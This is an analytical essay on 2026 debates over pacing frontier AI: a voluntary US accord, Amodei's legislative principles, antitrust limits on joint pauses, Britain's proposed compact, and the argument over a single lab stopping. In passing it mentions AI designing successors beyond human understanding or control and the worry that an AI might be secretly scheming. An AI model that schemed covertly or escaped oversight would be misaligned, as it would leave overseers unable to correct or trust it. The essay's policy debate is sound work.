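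But the accord also let the government respond to public alarm without legislating, five weeks before the midterm elections. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. When they can, voluntary action can leave the public worse off, because people may believe the companies are doing more than they are.

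Demand for a law continues despite the accord. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the public affairs scholar Steven Cohen, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Another scholar, Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on safety. In the 2027 debates, opponents of a bill may cite the accord as a reason to reject it, or supporters may use the accord as a draft.

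### Requests for binding limits from inside the industry

Some of the pressure for stricter rules comes from the labs themselves. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of July 2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories wanted an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They wanted this mainly because they worried that AI systems might design their successors faster than people could understand or control them.

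The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. One country could then act without waiting for an international agreement.

Amodei has called for stricter laws over time. Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because, he writes, nobody yet knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. In June 2026 he called for a system like aviation safety regulation, in which the government could block a dangerous model. His November essay added limits on speed. Stanton sets out the essay's five principles for legislation, which go well beyond the current rules in California, New York and the EU.

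| Principle | What a law would require | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, plus disclosure of serious incidents | SB 53 and the EU code cover part of this |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed testers, with government power to block release, internal use or training | The EU can restrict a model's access to its market |
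| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders at every frontier lab | None |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors | None |
| Pacing | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None |

Anthropic has begun adopting practices that legislators could copy. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

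The waiting period is feasible partly because it is short. If a lab trained such a model every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of the cycle. Research would slow by less than that, because staff could keep working with the previous model. A law requiring the same 14 days might therefore do little except establish that governments can set such a limit, though they could lengthen it later.

A law on pacing would be harder to write, because companies and evaluators have not agreed how to measure pace. It could also let foreign developers catch up. Amodei would address this by combining domestic limits with stronger controls on chips, remote access to data centres, theft and distillation.

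### Are companies writing their own rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. A law requiring the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out would cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Karpf would rather have existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold companies liable for harm.

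Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without government enforcement. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are backed by law and the threat of large fines. Embedded evaluators may hope for a job at the company if they earn far less than its engineers, or depend on its money if they earn as much. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

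His claim that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself is weaker. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, including Anthropic's. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company could put the public at risk by defecting. A government that could stop Anthropic from training a model or using it internally would have far more control over the company than SB 53 allows.

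A company can also support a good rule for selfish reasons. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it had a good chance of leading the market in substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed a year later and protected the ozone layer regardless of DuPont's motives.

The history of the RAISE Act suggests that comparing what a bill loses with what it keeps is a more useful way to look for capture than judging executives' sincerity. The final law dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and kept duties that the largest labs had mostly accepted already. If Congress does the same with Amodei's principles, it will pass the risk assessments and drop the power to block a model. Legislators can reduce the risk of capture by taking evidence from people who don't work for the labs and by exempting small companies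 from the main duties, as SB 53 does.

### May rivals lawfully agree to pause?

Labs could agree on a common limit without waiting for a law, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A lab that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little legal risk.

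Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause could be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

Felstead considers a version in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and tells labs when to pause. This would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. Labs would also struggle to make a pause both effective and lawful, because firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would make it work but also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

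Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might view a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a lab that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

A lab that publicly offers to pause if its rivals do is in a less certain legal position. It has made no agreement with them yet, but the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for inviting rivals to restrict competition, even when nobody accepted.

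Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services have already sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing to slow down, largely through their executives' public statements on 12 September. The subscribers don't object to each company choosing to slow down on its own. Competitors may lawfully reach the same decision independently, so the subscribers will have to show that the statements amounted to an agreement. They may also find it hard to prove that they lost anything, because there is no clear evidence that any company has slowed down.

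AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are compatible if companies want permission to coordinate until a law passes.

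Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the authorities instead. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. A lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a particular plan. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also suggests that Congress amend a law that protects joint research to cover temporary limits on output when they reduce a specific risk.

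A law requiring every lab to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Informal approval from officials would offer much less protection. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of an oil industry scheme did not make it lawful.

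### Britain's proposed compact

An American statute would not bind Chinese developers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could reach the governments of nearly all frontier developers.

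Voluntary practice is also most developed in disclosure and independent checks, which should make them easier to agree on than a limit on speed. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If negotiating those principles takes a long time, it could delay binding law in Britain.

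## The argument over whether one developer should stop alone

Governments may need years to agree on anything like Burnham's compact, and antitrust law may keep labs from pausing together in the meantime. A single lab can stop without waiting for a compact or a joint pause. In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agree that AI could cause a catastrophe argued over whether a lab should stop alone.

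The dispute centred on *Against SURA*, a post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the AI forecast *AI 2027*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a strategy he thinks is becoming too popular among people worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, published on 18 November 2026, added to the pressure on Anthropic in particular. Recursive self-improvement means AI building its own successors.

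### Alexander's case for keeping a lead

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA. It holds that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects others to keep racing. Its worried employees should resign, including those who work on safety. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

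Alexander would most like everyone, including governments, to pause together. Failing that, he wants the companies that care most about alignment (making AI reliably act as people intend) to agree on a pause among themselves. He objects to one of them stopping with no plan for what happens if the rest carry on.

He calls efforts to win a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He considers Plan A better but expects it to fail, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C. In his version of Plan C, careful companies stay as far ahead as they can until AI is about to become extremely dangerous. They then stop together, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. A careful company that stopped today would lose the lead this plan requires.

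Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. Its *When AI builds itself* disclosed that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and warned that AI might be able to build its own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that rivals would press ahead if only one company stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). On this view, a lone pause would change little except which company leads. Anthropic's condition for a pause is that several well-resourced labs in several countries stop "under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026).

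Nicholas Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) supports Alexander with an economic argument. Monitoring a model closely during training costs money, and delaying it when something looks wrong slows the company down. A company can take these precautions only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, Decker argues, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the lead. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, sponsored his post, though he says this didn't affect his views.

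The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes that self-improving software would produce an all-powerful AI. If it is right, there is little need for a pause or a lead to protect against one.

### Is there a lead to spend?

Rivals can catch up. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack within 23 days, and the best open-weight models trail by roughly half a year. The closer rivals are, the less time a careful company can slow down before losing its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. CA23 is a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place.

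Alexander's plan therefore depends on several companies cooperating. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped at the critical moment, they might have six or seven months before Chinese developers caught up. They would have to trust one another, overcome the antitrust problem and agree that the moment had come. Alexander accepts that they might fail.

It is also unclear how much they could reduce the risk in that time. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He thinks that today an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. Seven months would be useful but short by Amodei's estimate, and by Lifland's,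 no company or country now has a long enough lead.

Alexander's argument also requires careful labs to be much safer than careless ones. In Gan's three-lab model, a near-total halt by one lab reduces the risk even though its rivals keep going, because every lab in the model is equally dangerous. Alexander expects such a halt to increase the risk, because the lab that stops would be one of the safer ones.

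There is little evidence for such a large difference in safety. CA23, though critical of Anthropic, accepts that its models are better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave no developer a grade above D for its plans to keep control of highly advanced AI, and Alexander's plan depends on the ability to keep that control.

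### Does staying ahead amount to racing?

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Alexander's plan with the cruder talk of technology entrepreneurs who want their side to dominate. He finds Alexander's tone far more thoughtful but thinks both give the same advice, which is that people who believe they are the good side should build powerful AI as fast as they can, before the bad side does.

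The plans end differently, because Alexander's careful companies are supposed to stop just before the most dangerous step. Until then, an outsider could hardly tell them from companies that never intend to stop. They would also have to stop when their lead was worth the most money. Anthropic's record on stopping is mixed, since it abandoned its 2023 promise to pause but recently delayed a training run. Amodei rejects the idea that his company is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says it leads by example.

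Buterin's main objection is moral, and it rests on a principle from Alexander's earlier essays that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Racing fails this test because a company that is wrong about its own virtue can race just as well as one that is right. The history of the labs gives Buterin some support, because two attempts to be the careful company each added a competitor. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with powerful AI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they no longer trusted OpenAI.

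*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. He agrees that people should try as hard as they can to reach a bargain that benefits everyone, but if that fails, he doesn't think they should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army, and he wouldn't want a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

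Ben Pace replies with cases in which the better side's weapon is itself the danger. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. A hostile country is secretly building an arsenal so that it can take power by threatening everyone with extinction. A second country races to make the same threat first, so that it can take power and then disempower the hostile country. Pace asks whether, after stopping the hostile country, you would reward the second country or punish it too.

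Which comparison fits depends on how much safer it would be for a careful lab to build the most powerful AI first, and nobody knows that. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless lab builds it first. If the chance is only 5% when a careful lab does, the careful lab resembles Ukraine, and people should want it to stay in the race. If the chance is 28%, the careful lab is almost as dangerous as the careless one, and the risk it adds by speeding up the race could easily outweigh the two percentage points it removes.

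### A pause that ends if nobody joins

SURA, as Alexander defines it, has no plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that better versions do have one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defends a conditional pause:

1. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller-scale research into making models more capable.
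2. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and offers to work out a stronger definition with other companies and countries.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

A lab that did this could keep selling its existing models and would still have its staff if it had to resume, so it would be weaker but still able to compete.

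The choice in step 1 matters a great deal. Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks but continued its research. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay. The project estimates a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research. If the wait stayed in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. A pause that covered only large training runs would therefore gain little time directly, and would be worthwhile mainly if others joined.

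How likely others must be to join depends on what happens if they don't. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the lab carries on, *a* the chance if it stops alone and nobody joins, and *j* the chance if others join. If the probability that others join is *p*, stopping produces an overall risk of *a* − *p*(*a* − *j*). When *a* is greater than *r*, stopping reduces the risk only if *p* is more than:

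**(a − r)/(a − j)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 20% and *j* is 10%.

| Invented case | Risk if nobody joins (*a*) | Chance of others joining that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A careful lab stops for good and loses a valuable lead | 22% | 17% |
| It pauses for three months and then resumes | 20.5% | 5% |
| It stops for good, but its lead was worth little | 20.1% | 1% |
| Stopping reduces the risk even if nobody joins | Below 20% | None |

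Alexander's objection applies to the first case, and Irving's proposal resembles the second. Gan's model, in which all labs are equally dangerous, produces the last case. Much of the dispute is therefore about the value of *a*, which nobody has measured.

A short pause is worth trying at a lower chance of success than a permanent stop, but it may also persuade fewer people. If a permanent stop had a 20% chance of getting others to join and a three-month pause had only a 3% chance, the permanent stop would be worth trying in this example and the short pause would not. Rivals can also wait out a pause if they know when it will end.

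Irving doubts that a promise to stop if others stop is easier to get from companies than an actual pause, even though the promise seems less demanding because a lab gives up nothing until the others stop. To keep the promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which he says companies don't tend to do.

His own proposal has a milder version of this problem, since the pausing lab has to decide whether others have joined. Elon Musk's endorsement of Amodei's September essay, for instance, committed xAI to nothing specific. The lab could settle such cases by stating in advance what would count as joining, such as outside evaluators confirming that a rival had stopped its training runs. An open invitation to rivals would also carry the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

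Other critics fear that a pause would never end. Decker argues that nobody can prove an AI isn't secretly scheming, so anyone waiting for proof will wait forever. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart. But Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out the flames when you're on fire, in case you never get warm again. These arguments mostly concern a global pause. If one lab paused until a fixed date, investors could still fund other labs, and nobody would have to prove that AI was safe before the lab resumed.

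### Public resignations and the duty not to build

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four assumptions: that alignment is almost hopeless, at least during a race; that racing uses up valuable time; that resignations raise awareness and help to bring about a pause; and that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself. Evidence can bear on all of these except the last.

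Mowshowitz answers that SURA could be right even if all four were false, because there are other arguments for it. But he agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may never happen and many good outcomes would then have to come from Plan C. He also accepts that extreme forms of SURA could make Plan C less likely to succeed. He expects reasonable forms to help even without a global pause, though he isn't sure.

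By contrast, he considers it obvious that resignations work when people raise the alarm as they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, for example, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and after the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Kokotajlo later led the *AI 2027* project, which Alexander joined. The effect of resignations on the pace of AI is harder to see. The Anthropic researcher's resignation just before the September pledges, for instance, was only one of several pressures on the companies.

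The case for resigning also depends on the job. If a lab can replace an engineer within weeks, the resignation does it little harm and mainly brings publicity. A safety researcher with rare skills is harder to replace, so the lab may become less careful without them. Staff can also speak up without resigning, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. Carlsmith was working at Anthropic when he argued in his own name, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), that safe development requires an ability to hold capabilities back. Decker adds that companies will stop listening to critics who treat a job at a lab as proof of bad character.

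Mowshowitz's other main argument is that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need "a damn good reason" to continue. He isn't a deontologist, meaning someone who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their effects, so a good enough reason could justify continuing. But he puts the burden of proof on the labs, which would have to show that the world is safer with them in the race. Alexander instead asks his opponents to show that the world would be safer if a careful lab left. With so little evidence, either side will struggle to prove its case, so the choice of who has to prove it may decide the argument.

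### Would China carry on?

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That concern is a weak argument against a pause by one company, because if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of every Chinese developer. China could take the lead only if those two companies also stopped or slowed down a great deal.

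The argument is much stronger against a pause by the United States as a whole, because the country could lose its lead within months. Lifland still wants a conditional national pause in AI research and development, starting as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. If the Chinese government remained determined to race, he would have the country resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

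In response to the argument about China, he also says that if making AI safe takes many years, a lead of months isn't enough time, however well the leader uses it. The United States would then probably need an agreement with China even if it never paused alone.

There is little evidence on whether China would agree to a halt. President Trump said in June that he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing, and Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But agreeing to a hotline is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to a halt. Each side would also need a way to check that the other had stopped. Anthropic compares this problem to nuclear arms control and expects it to be harder, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the proposal "an extremely complex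 process of AI arms control".

Better intelligence about Chinese labs could settle some of this, but not how bad it would be for China to lead. People who most fear a world under authoritarian control will accept more risk to prevent it than people who most fear extinction. It makes little difference which country wins the race if nobody can control the AI it builds. Buterin has some sympathy for open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, so he is less inclined to assume that American companies should stay ahead.

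### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an act is excusable because someone else would otherwise do it. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. People who judge acts only by their effects will tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, because it treats his deepest convictions as one more factor to weigh. A safety researcher with a job offer from a frontier lab is in much the same position.

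Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that one person's act makes no difference in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He described 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each leaves one person hungry. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a large harm counts as harm, even if nobody can perceive it.

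This answers a bandit who says his share is too small to matter, but not one who says that another bandit would take his beans if he stayed at home. That second excuse, if true, can succeed for someone who judges only by effects. Even then, one bandit's refusal might lead others to refuse, just as one developer's restraint might spread to its rivals. Glover contrasted judging only by effects with what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, which is to refuse to take part whatever others do. He named it after the Russian novelist, who said that a lie might rule the world, but not with his help. Glover was wary of the principle because a person who refuses to do wrong can leave other people much worse off.

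Derek Parfit offered another answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. But together they killed him, and Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By this reasoning, if several labs each build a catastrophically dangerous system, none of them is excused because the others did the same.

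However, neither gunman does the victim any good, while Anthropic argues that it reduces the danger by taking part, because someone else would do it worse. Parfit's case doesn't refute that claim, but evidence could. The claim is true only if the benefits of Anthropic's own caution and its good influence on rivals outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race.

People who care only about effects can also favor stopping without being sure it would work. Shelly Kagan illustrated this reasoning in 2011 with a shop that orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25. A customer who decides not to buy one will probably change nothing, but has a one-in-25 chance of preventing an order for 25, which averages out to one chicken. Similarly, one developer's pause will probably fail to stop the race, but the small chance that it succeeds may still justify it.

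The arguments of Alexander, Irving and Decker depend on what a pause would achieve, so evidence about rivals should matter to them. It can't settle the question for someone who holds the Solzhenitsyn principle, because that person would refuse to build dangerous AI even if refusing changed nothing.

Amodei's position doesn't fit clearly on either side. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding this. Rivals might well carry on, and then stopping would only change who leads, according to the argument Anthropic made in June. He could answer that such a stop would be a warning governments couldn't ignore, but supporters of SURA hope a stop now would do the same.
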